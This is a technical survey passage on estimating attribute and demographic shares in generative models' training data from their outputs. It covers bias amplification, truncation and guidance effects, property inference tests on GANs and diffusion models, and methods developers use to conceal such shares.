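The most detailed comparison is by Zhang and colleagues, who trained their own models and tracked attribute shares throughout training. They used CelebA and DeepFashion, a set of over 800,000 clothing photographs, and studied 26 clothing attributes such as sleeve length, neckline and fabric. Their main model was a large diffusion model, and they also trained two smaller ones and BigGAN, a GAN from 2018. None of the models received labels or prompts. At each saved stage of training, the team generated 10,000 images and labelled them with a classifier trained on the same dataset. The classifier's average accuracy was 91.7% for faces and 90.5% for clothes.

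The researchers used the same classifier to label the real images, so that its errors would affect both counts. For the real images they used the validation set, which was kept out of training, because a classifier can do unrealistically well on images it was trained on. They then averaged the absolute values of the attribute shifts over two groups of attributes.

| Dataset | Clear-cut attributes | Attributes on a spectrum |
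|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.71 points | 3.25 points |
| DeepFashion | 0.98 points | 4.73 points |

In CelebA, the clear-cut attributes include eyeglasses, hats, baldness and gender. The less clear-cut ones include "young", "big nose", "smiling" and "attractive". Training from three different random starting points produced roughly the same shares, so the gaps are not specific to a single run.

These averages are the lowest values reached during training, and those for CelebA fluctuated after 300,000 training steps. Zhang and colleagues also tried two ways of sampling from the diffusion model and kept the one with smaller shifts, because they wanted to test "less biased generations". An auditor can't assume that a developer stopped training when the shifts were smallest or chose the sampling method that reduces them.

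An average shift of 0.71 points can also be large for a rare attribute. The classifier's published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 7% of the CelebA validation photographs show eyeglasses and about 2% show a bald person. A shift of 0.71 points would be about a tenth of the eyeglasses share and a third of the bald share. Many of the clear-cut attributes are rare, and an attribute with a 2% share can't fall by more than two points.

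The comparison set adds some uncertainty. CelebA has roughly 20 photographs of each celebrity, with about 8,000 celebrities in the training set and 1,000 others in the validation set. Gender rarely varies between pictures of the same person, so the validation set is closer to a sample of 1,000 than of 20,000, and its share of men could differ from the training share by about three percentage points by chance. To check for sampling error, Zhang and colleagues drew sets of 10,000 photographs from the validation set and found much smaller shifts than in the generated images. But those sets contained the same 1,000 celebrities, so the check couldn't detect error from the choice of celebrities. DeepFashion's split is random, and its shifts were no smaller, which suggests that this choice isn't the main cause of the shifts in CelebA.

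The DeepFashion figure for clear-cut attributes has a different weakness. Two of the seven attributes, leather and square necklines, had little chance of showing a shift because the classifier detected none of the true examples of either in the validation images. Its accuracy was still about 98% for leather and 99% for square necklines, because both are so rare that it could score well by almost always predicting that the attribute was absent.

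### Why gradual attributes shift more

A classifier gives each image a score and answers yes if the score is above a cutoff t. If every generated image scores slightly higher than its real counterpart, by an amount δ, the share of yes answers grows by the fraction of images whose scores lay just below the cutoff:

shift = ∫ f(x) dx, from t − δ to t,

where f is the density of the scores. For a small δ this is roughly δ × f(t), so the same small change in the images has a larger effect where scores are crowded around the cutoff.

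Few faces are borderline for eyeglasses, so the density of scores at the cutoff might be 0.005. Raising all scores by 0.5 would then move only about 0.25% of the images across the cutoff. If the density for "young" is 0.1, the same change would move 5% of them. A generator that smoothed skin slightly could therefore raise the share of faces classified as young by several percentage points without making any face look clearly younger.

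Zhang and colleagues used this density to sort the attributes, placing those above 0.01 on the spectrum side. The sorting mostly agrees with an earlier study in which two people labelled 1,000 CelebA images and usually disagreed more about the spectrum attributes. But the sorting depends partly on the classifier. When the team switched to a different type of network, blond hair, bangs and five-o'clock shadow moved to the spectrum side, although the average shifts stayed similar.

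A large measured shift for a gradual attribute can therefore come from a trivial change in the images. A weak classifier can also make a real change look smaller than it is. For "oval face", the published figures imply that the classifier detects 46% of the faces that have the label and wrongly flags about 19% of the others. By the rule for comparing two sets with one labeller, a real change of ten points would appear as less than three. Because both errors are possible, the average of 3.25 points is hard to interpret. Clear-cut attributes test the generator better. For eyeglasses, about 97% of any real change would appear in the classifier's results.

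### What could explain the disagreement

The studies differ in almost every respect, as the table shows.

| Generator and training data | Images labelled per model | Labeller | Outputs compared with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 on FFHQ | 10,000 | Classifiers, uncorrected | More imbalanced on seven attributes |
| StyleGAN2-ADA on FairFace mixes | 1,000 | People | Same mix, within about three points |
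| StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin on CelebA-HQ | 12,000, some repeated | Classifier, corrected | Less imbalanced |
| Large diffusion model on CelebA | 10,000 | One classifier for both sets | Average shifts of 0.71 and 3.25 points |

Sample size alone can explain the apparent disagreement between the first two rows. Most of the shifts implied for FFHQ are four points or less, and the largest is for smiling, which the FairFace experiment didn't measure. A test with 1,000 faces per model could easily have missed shifts of two or three points in race.

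Labelling errors are a less likely explanation for the FFHQ result. If the classifier's error rates are the same on real and generated faces, they can only shrink the measured difference. For labelling errors to account for the whole fall in eyeglasses, the classifier would have to be much worse on generated faces, for example detecting 78% of eyeglasses in them and 95% in photographs. Teo and colleagues found differences of at most about two percentage points for gender and black hair. The results for smiling and age are easier to doubt, because a slight change in the images can move many faces across the classifier's cutoff.

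Truncation would push every attribute in the direction that Tan and colleagues observed, and they don't mention a truncation setting when they describe their sampling. Any truncation can't have been strong, because moving codes halfway to the average raised the share of white faces by about 20 points in the test by Pries and colleagues, and the rise in Tan and colleagues' experiment was about two points. Mild truncation remains possible, but it would make the CelebA-HQ result harder to explain, because truncated outputs should look more imbalanced than the training data, and the CelebA-HQ outputs looked less imbalanced.

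Architecture mattered in the one experiment that isolated it. With the data and the classifier held constant, Zhang and colleagues found considerably larger shifts in BigGAN than in their large diffusion model, although the two scored about equally on a standard measure of quality, variety and novelty. They suggest this may be because GANs tend to drop parts of the data. The smaller of their two usable diffusion models also had larger shifts than the large one. But StyleGAN2 gave opposite results in the FFHQ and CelebA-HQ comparisons, so that conflict would have to come from the datasets, the labelling or an unreported sampling setting rather than the type of network.

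The size of these shifts matters more to an auditor than the argument about their direction. The implied fall in eyeglasses from 20.1% to 16.5% divides the odds by about 1.28. If the auditor allows for an error of that size in either direction and assumes that all training images had equal weight, a corrected output share of 18% means a training share between 14.6% and 21.9%. The factor for Black faces in the same generator is about 1.4, so she would need a wider allowance for a rare group.

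### Generated counts that the data never contained

The face studies compare attributes that are present in both sets of images. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, trained GANs and variational autoencoders, another type of generator, on simple artificial images that all had the same value of some property. When every training image had six coloured dots, the generated images had from four to nine. When every training image had three objects, most outputs had between two and five.

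The counts in the generated images centred on the correct number, with a slight tendency to be too high, and spread more widely for larger numbers. Lack of data wasn't the cause, since the training sets had between 100,000 and a million images. Among other properties, the models reproduced an object's location quite precisely but were less exact about how much of a disc was red.

Zhao and colleagues then trained the models on discs with two different proportions of red. When the discs were 30% or 90% red, the outputs formed two separate clusters, each as spread out as if the model had trained on that proportion alone. When the discs were 30% or 40% red, the clusters merged, and the most common output was about 35% red, a proportion that never occurred in the training data.

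This helps explain why eyeglasses are a better attribute to count than "young". Blurring two kinds of image leaves their shares almost unchanged if they are far apart, but if they are close together, the generator can fill the gap between them, and the count then depends on where the labeller puts the cutoff. The same effect limits what an auditor can infer from the number of objects in an output, because a generator that sometimes draws groups of seven people may have learned only from groups of five, six and eight.

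The same experiments also tested combinations of attributes, such as an object's shape and colour. A model trained on about 20 combinations mostly repeated them, while one trained on about 80 also produced new ones. Large photographic collections contain far more variety than either training set, so generators trained on them probably produce new combinations too, as the one steered by Nie and colleagues appeared to do. The models in these experiments were small by current standards, but the pattern held for both types of generator and for several network designs.

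### How much truncation changes a share

The comparisons so far mostly concern a generator's ordinary outputs. Truncation replaces each latent code w with

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄),

where w̄ is the average code and ψ is the truncation setting. At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and at 0.5 each code moves halfway to the average.

A simple model shows why truncation reduces small groups by the largest proportion. It assumes that a face has an attribute when its code lies more than *a* standard deviations from the average in one direction, and that codes follow a bell curve in that direction. Truncation multiplies each code's distance from the average by ψ, so only codes that started more than *a*/ψ standard deviations away still produce the attribute.

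| Share without truncation | At ψ = 0.75 | At ψ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36.8% | 30.6% |
| 18% | 11.1% | 3.4% |
| 4% | 1.0% | 0.02% |

The last row is close to the fall from 4% to 0% that Maluleke and colleagues found for Black faces at ψ = 0.5. (With 1,000 labelled faces, a count of zero is compatible with a true share of up to 0.3%.) The model is too simple to predict every case. For white faces, it predicts a rise from 57.2% to only 64.2% at ψ = 0.5, but Pries and colleagues measured a rise to 77.7%.

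To follow the change more closely, Maluleke and colleagues generated 10,000 faces at each of eleven settings from 0 to 1, for the FFHQ model and the three FairFace models. These were too many for people to label, so they used a classifier, which was 84% accurate. They had trained it on both photographs and generated faces. The generated faces came from extra generators, each trained on a single racial category, so their labels were known.

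Truncation increased the share of whichever group was in the majority. This was white faces in the FFHQ model and Black faces in the model trained on 80% Black faces, so truncation was exaggerating the imbalance in the data rather than favouring one race. Truncated outputs therefore usually show an auditor which group was larger but overstate the difference. An auditor who knows ψ could try to correct for this, but the simple model is too inaccurate to rely on.

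People who choose images by eye still have a reason to use truncation, because annotators in paired comparisons judged the more heavily truncated FFHQ faces to be more realistic every time.

### What guidance does in theory

Guidance has a formula of the same kind. If p(x) is the probability that a diffusion model produces image x without a request, and p(y | x) is the probability that x belongs to the requested class y, guidance of strength w aims for a distribution proportional to

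p(x) × p(y | x)^w.

At strength 0, the request has no effect. Strength 1 gives the ordinary conditional distribution, which a faithful model should produce when asked for y. Higher strengths give the class probability extra weight.

Suppose 20% of a generator's faces have eyeglasses and the user requests smiling faces. A classifier gives a 0.9 probability of smiling to every face without eyeglasses and 0.6 to every face with them. At strength 1, the weights are 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 without eyeglasses and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 with them, so 14.3% of the results have eyeglasses (0.12 / 0.84). At strength 4, the weights are 0.8 × 0.9⁴ = 0.525 and 0.2 × 0.6⁴ = 0.026, and the share falls to 4.7%.

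The first fall, from 20% to 14.3%, is correct, because smiling faces in this example have eyeglasses less often. Only the second fall, from 14.3% to 4.7%, is a distortion. An auditor who compares strongly guided images with the whole collection would treat the two falls as one.

Guidance can also favour the smaller group. If the classifier's probabilities were reversed, with 0.9 for faces with eyeglasses and 0.6 for the rest, the share of faces with eyeglasses would rise from 20% to 27.3% at strength 1 and 55.9% at strength 4.

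The problem can also occur when the groups' average probabilities are equal. For example, if every face in one group scores 0.6, while half the faces in another score 0.99 and half score 0.21, both groups average 0.6 and keep their relative sizes at strength 1. At strength 4, the average of the fourth powers is 0.13 in the first group and 0.48 in the second, so the second group grows almost fourfold relative to the first. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, prove that the formula preserves the ratio between groups at every strength if the full distribution of these probabilities is the same in each group.

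Real samplers only approximate the formula, because they apply guidance to noisy, half-finished images at each step, and the steps don't combine into exactly the intended distribution. Kim and colleagues could extend their proof to the images a sampler actually produces only for normally distributed data and a particularly simple guidance function. An auditor can use the formula to anticipate the direction of a change but should measure its size.

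### Guidance in practice

On CelebA, Kim and colleagues used a separate classifier to guide an unconditional diffusion model towards smiling or blond faces, at eight guidance strengths from 0 to 13. They generated 256 images for each request and strength, repeated this with six random seeds, and recorded the share of women. The highest and lowest shares differed by 20.6 percentage points for smiling faces and 39.2 for blond ones.

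These ranges overstate the distortion because they include strength 0, where the request has no effect, so part of the change is the difference between all faces and blond faces. Zhang and colleagues' classifier figures for CelebA imply that about 57% of its validation photographs show women. If the unguided model starts near that share, a range of 39 points means that nearly every blond face was a woman's at some strength. Most blond people in CelebA are women, so much of that rise would be correct.

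A second test separates the two effects better. Kim and colleagues coloured a set of handwritten digits red or green, with the share of red rising in even steps from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. They then trained a diffusion model to draw each digit on request. At guidance strength 1, the generated shares were about two points from the training shares. The gap grew as guidance increased, with about two thirds of the growth between the two lowest strengths. The ideal formula can also produce the largest change at the first step. Under that formula, a digit that is red 20% of the time at strength 1 would be red 5.9% of the time at strength 2 and 1.5% at strength 3.

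They then guided the same diffusion model with a classifier trained on digits whose colours they had reversed, and the shares moved in the opposite direction. Since the diffusion model and its training data were unchanged, the classifier must have determined which colour gained. On CelebA, Kim and colleagues trained the classifier to give men and women similar distributions of probabilities, and the ranges fell from 20.6 to 3.5 points for smiling and from 39.2 to 12.4 points for blond hair.

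Text-to-image models usually rely on classifier-free guidance, so the images they make without a prompt affect the result. If all images within a group respond alike, the ideal odds of a group at strength w are

odds(w) = odds(1) × [odds(1) / odds(0)]^(w − 1),

where odds(0) applies without a prompt. An occupation whose share of women equals the share without a prompt doesn't change as guidance increases. Occupations with a higher share gain women, and those with a lower share lose them.

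Kim and colleagues plotted the share of women at low and high guidance strengths for 25 occupations and looked for the share that stayed the same at both. It was 61% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% for FLUX.2, two widely used text-to-image models, so in either model an occupation with 55% women at low guidance would tend to become more male at high guidance. They infer that the models lean towards women when they have no prompt. To check this, they made the empty prompt more male, and the unchanged share fell to 52% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 50% for FLUX.2.

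The 61% figure would be only a rough estimate of the share of women in the training pictures of people. Even in the simple case of the coloured digits, the same method gave 45% red when the true overall share was 50%. The text-to-image models also have more complicated histories. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers may have changed the gender balance in the data or in the training objective, but they can't investigate further because neither model's training data is public.

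An auditor who controls the guidance setting would do best to count at strength 1, where each digit's share stayed within two points of its share in the training data. But text-to-image models make poorer images at low strengths, so Kim and colleagues left the lowest settings out of most of their tests of those models. They also discarded images in which software found no person or the gender classifier was less than 70% confident. An auditor counting at strength 1 may therefore have more images she can't label, and she would have to check whether one group loses more of its images than another.

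## Blind tests of estimating a training-set proportion

The researchers in the previous section labelled both the training images and the outputs, then compared the two. An outside auditor has only the outputs and must estimate the training share from them. Privacy researchers have tested this whole task under the name of property inference, which means using access to a model to estimate an overall fact about its training set, such as the share of men. The experimenter trains a generator on data with a chosen share, hides that share from the estimator, and then measures the gap between the estimate and the truth. This gap includes the full effect of the labeller's mistakes, which partly cancel when the same labeller counts both the training images and the outputs.

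### Forty GANs for each property

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs*, ran the first tests of this kind on generators. They present the person making the estimate as an attacker seeking a trade secret, but add that a fairness auditor could use the same method. For each of five properties, they trained 40 target GANs, eight at each of five training-set shares (30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%). The properties were the share of men in CelebA, the share of men in the Asian Face Age Dataset (AFAD), the share of 18- to 20-year-olds in AFAD as opposed to people in their thirties, the share of zeros among handwritten zeros and ones, and the share of high earners in US census records.

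In the basic method, the estimator draws 20,000 random samples from a GAN, labels them with a classifier and reports the measured share without correction. The mean error was 2.4 percentage points for gender in CelebA, 2.9 for income and 9.7 for age. Always answering 50% would give a mean error of 12 points, because all the true shares lie between 30% and 70%. Counting was far more accurate than that for gender and income, but only slightly more accurate for age.

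The age classifier was right only about 80% of the time, which could explain the whole error. Suppose it recognised 70% of the younger faces and 90% of the older ones. Even with perfect generators, the estimates for the five shares would then be 28%, 34%, 40%, 46% and 52%, a mean error of 10 points. Someone who knew the classifier's accuracy for each age group could have corrected the estimates.

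A test with a downloaded gender classifier shows how much of the error came from the classifier and how much from the generators. Men made up 30% of the AFAD training faces, but the classifier labelled 56% of the training photographs and an average of 59% of the outputs as male. The generators therefore account for about three points of the 29-point error, and the classifier for the rest. An auditor with only the outputs would have reported a male majority in a dataset that was 70% female. A second downloaded classifier worked well on the same faces, but the auditor couldn't have known which to trust without some labelled faces of a similar kind.

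### Optimised latent codes

Zhou and colleagues also designed a method for an estimator who can choose the latent codes and wants to draw only a few images. It uses shadow models, which are stand-ins that the estimator trains on data with known shares. She works as follows:

1. From photographs similar to the target's, she builds 100 datasets, 20 at each share from 30% to 70%, and trains a GAN on each.
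2. She draws 100 random latent codes, runs all of them through every shadow GAN, and measures the share in each GAN's images.
3. She adjusts the codes by gradient descent to bring the measured shares as close as possible to the known ones across all the shadow GANs.
4. She runs the finished codes through the target GAN and counts.

Optimising the codes differs from steering towards an attribute because the codes are supposed to form a representative set. With 100 codes, the mean error for gender in CelebA was 9.8 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that optimised codes are more accurate and more stable than random ones when the estimator has fewer than about 150 images.

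That conclusion is doubtful, because 100 random codes already give a fairly accurate estimate. At a share of 50%, the estimate's standard error is five percentage points, so with a faithful generator and a perfect labeller it is off by about four points on average (0.8 × 5). For a real generator, this chance error combines with whatever error remains at 20,000 images. The third column of the table gives the calculated combined error, and the other two give published errors.

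| Property | 20,000 random codes | 100 random codes (calculated) | 100 optimised codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, CelebA | 2.4 points | 4.3 points | 9.8 points |
| Age, AFAD | 9.7 points | 9.8 points | 10.1 points |
| Income, census | 2.9 points | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |

For gender in CelebA, the optimised codes had more than twice the error that random codes should have. Even 25 random codes should have a smaller error, of about eight points. Increasing the optimised set to 200 codes raised the error to 12.6 points, slightly worse than always answering 50%. For age and income, the two approaches perform about equally well.

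The published curves for random codes fit this arithmetic. For gender in AFAD at a 50% share, the error fell from 17.8 points with four images, the smallest sample, to 3.7 points with 1,024. Chance alone gives a mean error of about 19 points with four images.

Zhou and colleagues also directly compared one optimised estimate for each target with 80 random ones of the same size. At small sizes, the optimised estimates won most of the comparisons in every task except CelebA gender. But counting wins doesn't measure their size, and the averages for age and income indicate that the wins in those tasks were mostly small.

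For CelebA gender, the estimates also stayed close to the true proportion on average when the shadow GANs had a different design and were trained on a different set of face images. Zhou and colleagues interpreted this as robustness. However, separately trained GANs turn the same code into unrelated faces, so the optimised codes may have behaved like an ordinary random sample, which an auditor can draw without training 100 extra GANs.

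### Diffusion models

In *PriSampler*, Hu and Pang (2023) repeated the test on 20 diffusion models trained on CelebA faces. They trained four types of model, each on sets that were 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% male. They used 1,000 photographs for two of the types and 50,000 for the other two. The estimator had no information about the type of model or the sampler, the procedure that turns noise into an image. The mean errors for the three samplers were 2.2, 2.5 and 2.8 percentage points, and the largest single error was 6.8. Always guessing 30% would have given a mean error of 12 points.

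Changing the sampler sometimes mattered more than these averages suggest. In all five models of the original type introduced by Ho and colleagues, switching from a sampler that adds fresh noise to one that doesn't lowered the measured share of men, by four points on average. The noisy sampler's figures came from only 500 images each, but chance is unlikely to explain five falls of that size. In another type of model, the same change moved the share by less than three points. The size of the training set had no clear effect. With one sampler and a true share of 30%, the estimate was about 25% for 1,000 training photographs, 29% for 10,000 and 26% for 50,000.

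Hu and Pang also tested released diffusion models that other researchers had trained on FFHQ. Because FFHQ has no attribute labels, they used their classifier's count of the training photographs as the true value, so this test measures the generators' errors but leaves out most of the classifier's. Across two models, each sampled in two ways, the largest gap between the outputs and the training photographs was four percentage points. The share with eyeglasses fell from 29.4% in the training photographs to between 26.4% and 27.8% in the outputs, as it had fallen in StyleGAN2.

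The classifier that Tan and colleagues used implies that only about 20% of FFHQ faces have eyeglasses. Changing the classifier therefore shifts the estimate for this dataset by about nine points, while changing the generator shifted it by at most three.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Privacy and Fairness Risks in Sharing Diffusion Models*, considered an organisation that shares a diffusion model instead of its data. They varied an attribute's share of the training set from 10% to 90% and let the recipient draw only 200 samples. The recipient's estimates were typically off by less than 10 percentage points. The largest errors were for age in AFAD, where their classifier missed 20% of the younger faces and labelled 10% of the older ones as younger. With those error rates, a true share of 10% younger faces would be measured as 17%, and 90% as 73%. CLIP was 91% accurate and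 gave better estimates of age.

They also derived a guarantee for the estimate. If a labeller has an overall error rate of d, the chance that an estimate from n images is off by at least ε + d is no more than

2 exp(−2nε²).

With 150 images and a labeller that is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that the estimate is off by 20 percentage points or more is below 10%. This guarantee covers only the attribute's share of the outputs, and it assumes that the labeller's two kinds of mistake cancel out, which they clearly didn't in AFAD. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that no formula gives the difference between the output share and the training share, but in their experiments it tended to be below five points.

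Luo and colleagues found much larger errors for GANs and a variational autoencoder than for diffusion models. When they estimated the share of men among smiling faces in CelebA, where the true value was 50%, the errors were 0.4 to 5.6 points for three diffusion models, 9 to 17 points for two GANs and about 20 points for the variational autoencoder. In the worst case, a GAN trained on digits produced zeros 80% of the time when half its training images were zeros. GANs don't always give such large errors. Zhou and colleagues had a mean error of 2.4 points for gender in CelebA, using a different GAN design and 40,000 training photographs, while Luo and colleagues used 6,000.

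### Small groups

Bias audits are often about groups much smaller than 30%. Zhou and colleagues tested a group of people below that share only once, on 21 GANs trained on data that was 20% male, using codes optimised on shadow models with shares between 30% and 70%. Eight of the 21 estimates (38%) were within two points of the truth, and the researchers conclude that the method still works outside that range. But 100 random draws from a faithful generator would also come that close roughly 38% of the time, so the shadow models seem to have added nothing. The other 13 estimates missed by at least two points, which is a tenth of a 20% share and would be all of a 2% share.

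When the training share was 10%, Hu and Pang's eight estimates ranged from 6.4% to 11.0%, and half were below 8%. The largest error was only 3.6 points, but it could have led an auditor to conclude that the group was about a third smaller than it was.

Their tests on tables of records isolate the generator's contribution. A generated census record has a column for race, so nobody has to label it. The diffusion model they trained on US census records gave these shares:

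| Race, in the dataset's categories | Training share | Output share |
|---|---|---|
| White | 85.34% | 88.15% |
| Black | 9.64% | 8.88% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 3.21% | 1.90% |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 0.98% | 0.62% |
| Other | 0.83% | 0.45% |

The majority's share grew and every minority's share shrank. The three smallest groups lost between 37% and 46% of their shares, although none lost more than 1.3 percentage points. A marital status category with a share of 0.06% fell to 0.01%. The method is precise for proportions of any size, as Hu and Pang conclude, only if the error is measured in percentage points. For the smallest racial group, the generator divided the odds by about 1.85. To allow for a loss like this, an auditor would need a range almost as wide as the one for a factor of two. These figures come from one model and one dataset, and image generators may shrink the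 shares of small groups by more or less than this.

An auditor could run a simpler test of whether a group appears in the training data at all, which *QuanText* (2026) describes as property existence inference. A confirmed example in the outputs would be evidence that the group is present, though generators can produce combinations of attributes that were not in the training data. An absence from the outputs would not show that the group is missing from the data.

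### How a developer can hide the share

PriSampler is a method for preventing auditors from estimating the training proportion by counting outputs. Like the latent distribution shifting that Tan and colleagues used, it pushes each sample to one side of a flat boundary, here between men and women. It does this partway through denoising, then completes the remaining steps as usual. By sending equal numbers to each side, Hu and Pang made models trained on 10% men produce about 50% men. Across the models they protected, the proportion differed from 50% by less than one percentage point on average.

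The images became less like the training photographs. For one model, the Fréchet distance rose from 24.9 to 46.8. An outsider who has seen only the altered outputs might not notice, because she has no earlier figure to compare. She can run an unmodified sampler and count again if she can download the model, but not if she can reach it only through the developer's website.

Hiding two attributes at once was harder. When the training data were 30% male and 79.4% young, one protected model's outputs were 51.0% male but still 57.4% young. The developer could instead discard surplus images after generation, but reaching an even split for a group with a 10% share would mean discarding 80% of all images.

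Changing the training data is another way to hide an attribute's share of the original data. Luo and colleagues resampled a dataset before training to make its proportions differ as much as possible from the original ones. Estimates of the original share were then about as inaccurate as random guesses, while classifiers trained on the outputs lost at most about 5% of their accuracy. Zhou and colleagues added images to even out a set of digits, and the estimates moved towards the new mix. As with pictures discarded before training, counting outputs can still give an accurate estimate of the share in the training data, but not of the share in the original collection.

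*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference gives developers little reason to worry about privacy, because it reveals a fact about a dataset rather than about a particular person. It makes an exception for a model trained on one person's phone, since facts about that data are also facts about the phone's owner. Hu and Pang mention that a developer might still want to keep a proportion secret for commercial reasons or to avoid accusations of discrimination.

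### Later work on other kinds of data

Few researchers have followed up these tests on images. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) surveys the risks of diffusion models and discusses only PriSampler under property inference. Newer studies mostly use other kinds of data. *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) calculates properties of training graphs, which are networks of connected points, from the graphs a model generates.

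*Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) describes two attacks on language models. The first again counts outputs. For each of several prompts, the attacker finds the share of outputs with the property, ignoring any the labeller can't classify, and then averages the shares. In the second, the attacker fine-tunes shadow models on data with known shares, records statistics from their outputs, and learns a rule for estimating the share from those statistics.

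For images, calibration would be a better use of shadow models than optimising latent codes. If shadow GANs trained on 30% men also produced a measured share of 59%, the estimator would learn to map a measured 59% to a training share of 30%. This would correct the labeller's and the generator's errors together. But calibration requires labelled photographs similar to the target's and a good copy of its training procedure, and an auditor of a commercial model usually has neither.

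Some models can be made to reproduce individual training examples, and an auditor could count the attributes of those instead. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) warns that this often fails for language models, because the extracted examples are typically a biased sample of the data.

### Estimating how much of a known collection a model used

A different approach starts from pictures the auditor already has. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) estimates what fraction of a given collection a developer used for training. For example, a photographer might suspect that a company trained on part of her archive. The method feeds her pictures to the model and measures how the model responds, such as how well a diffusion model predicts the noise added to each one. Models tend to do slightly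 better on pictures they have trained on. An auditor therefore can't use this method with generated samples alone.

The difference is too weak to classify pictures one by one, so the method estimates a mixture. If a fraction π of the collection was in the training data, the scores of the whole collection follow

p(score) = π × p(score for used pictures) + (1 − π) × p(score for unused pictures).

To find out how unused pictures score, Łapacz and colleagues make altered versions of the collection with a different type of image generator. These pictures are new, so the model can't have trained on them. But they carry traces of the generator, which could affect the scores. The team therefore passes the original pictures through that generator's image compressor and decompressor, to leave similar traces in both sets. They then estimate π with a standard statistical procedure.

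The tests covered five large generators trained on ImageNet, using collections of 1,000 pictures. Four were autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece, and the fifth was a diffusion model. The lowest mean error was 5.8 percentage points, for RAR-XXL. The diffusion model's mean error was 22 to 28 points, depending on the statistical procedure. Always answering 50% would do about as well if the true fractions were spread evenly between zero and one. When real pictures known to be absent from the training data replaced the artificial substitutes, the diffusion model's error fell to between 7 and 10 points, so most of the error came from the substitutes.

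Łapacz and colleagues estimate that their method takes 42.5 minutes on one A100 processor for RAR-XXL. An earlier method would need more than 1,500 hours to train even one shadow model.

An auditor could try to turn these fractions into an attribute share. Suppose she knows that all the training photographs came from a public collection of 20,000 pictures with eyeglasses and 80,000 without, and estimates that the developer used 60% of the first group and 50% of the second. The training set would then hold 12,000 pictures with eyeglasses and 40,000 without, so the eyeglasses share would be 23%. If both fractions were off by six points in opposite directions, the share could be anywhere from 19% to 27%. Errors of 22 points, as on the diffusion model, would widen this range to between 12% and 42%.

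The method tests which pictures the developer used to train the model, so in principle the result wouldn't depend on how heavily the developer weighted each one. In practice, a picture used more often in training may be easier to detect, so the weighting could still have some effect on the result.

Methods that recover the data mixture of a language model, such as *LLMSurgeon*, still have the weighting problem. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* defines a mixture as the probability of drawing from each source during training, which can differ greatly from the source's share of the files. Developers of multilingual models often raise each language's share to the power 1/T and rescale the results to sum to one, so that rare languages appear more often. Several of the models in the survey used T = 3.33. If two languages make up 99% and 1% of the text, this setting draws the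 rarer one about 20% of the time, so a perfect estimate of its share of the mixture would be about 20%, not 1%.

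## Text-to-image models with searchable training data

An auditor who counts the women in Stable Diffusion's images of engineers must decide which training images to treat as images of engineers before she can compare the two sets. The model's training dataset, LAION, is public, so researchers can try different comparisons and see how the result changes.

Auditors can search the captions for the word "engineer", which misses engineers whose captions don't mention the job. They can also use software to find pictures of people who look like engineers, but the results then depend on how the software classifies engineers. Both searches return real training pictures, though the share of women can differ between them.

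### Sixty-two occupations

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared training and generated images for 62 occupations. For each occupation, they took 500 random LAION images whose captions named it and generated 500 images from each of four prompts, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. For engineers, the prompts asked for a photo of the face of an engineer, a portrait photo of an engineer, a photo of an engineer smiling and a photo of an engineer at work.

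They labelled gender with CLIP and kept only images that showed a single face and for which CLIP was at least 90% confident. Seven people checked 200 of the images, and CLIP agreed with their majority on 98%. If G is the percentage of women in the outputs and T the percentage in the training images, their measure is

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|.

The measure is positive when the outputs are further from an even split than the training images are. It averaged 12.57 percentage points for version 1.4, so the model seemed to exaggerate the data's imbalances considerably.

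But on average, 59.5% of the captions revealed the person's gender through a name, a pronoun or a word such as "woman", while none of the prompts did. Caption writers were more likely to mention gender when it was unusual for the job. Among mechanics, captions revealed the gender of 68% of the women and 30% of the men.

This difference alone can look like amplification. Women made up 17.6% of the sampled mechanics, but removing 68% of the women and 30% of the men leaves a group that is about 9% female. A faithful model should therefore draw about 9% women when asked for a mechanic with no mention of gender. An auditor who compared that 9% with the 17.6% for all mechanics would wrongly conclude that the model had made the imbalance worse.

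Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without the gendered captions. They also replaced the random captions with the 500 closest in meaning to each prompt, as measured by a separate language model. For "president", some of the random captions described heads of companies and sports bodies, while the closest captions, like the generated images, mostly depicted heads of state.

| Training images used for comparison | Amplification, version 1.4 | Amplification, version 1.5 |
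|---|---|---|
| Random captions naming the occupation | 12.57 points | 12.07 points |
| The same, without gendered captions | 8.66 points | 7.97 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 points | 6.01 points |
| Most similar captions, without gendered ones | 4.35 points | 3.59 points |

The model and its outputs were the same in every row, so about two thirds of the apparent amplification came from the choice of training images for comparison. The remaining amplification varied by prompt. In version 1.4, amplification for the prompt for a photo of the face fell from 10.24 points to 1.11, which chance could explain. For the portrait photo prompt, it fell only from 17.57 to 8.72.

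Some of the remainder could come from further differences in wording, such as a caption that mentions a beard. Guidance and CLIP's text encoder could also contribute. Stable Diffusion uses the encoder to process prompts, and the encoder's training data is not public. The developers also trained version 1.5 for longer on LAION-Aesthetics, a subset chosen for image quality, which gave those pictures extra weight.

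### The engineer example

Seshadri and colleagues introduce their argument with the example of engineers. Women make up 25% of all the matching training images and 10% of the generated ones, which looks like strong amplification. But they make up 40% of the training images with gendered captions and 10% of those without, so each group must be half of the total (0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25). The model exactly reproduces the share of women in the training images without gendered captions.

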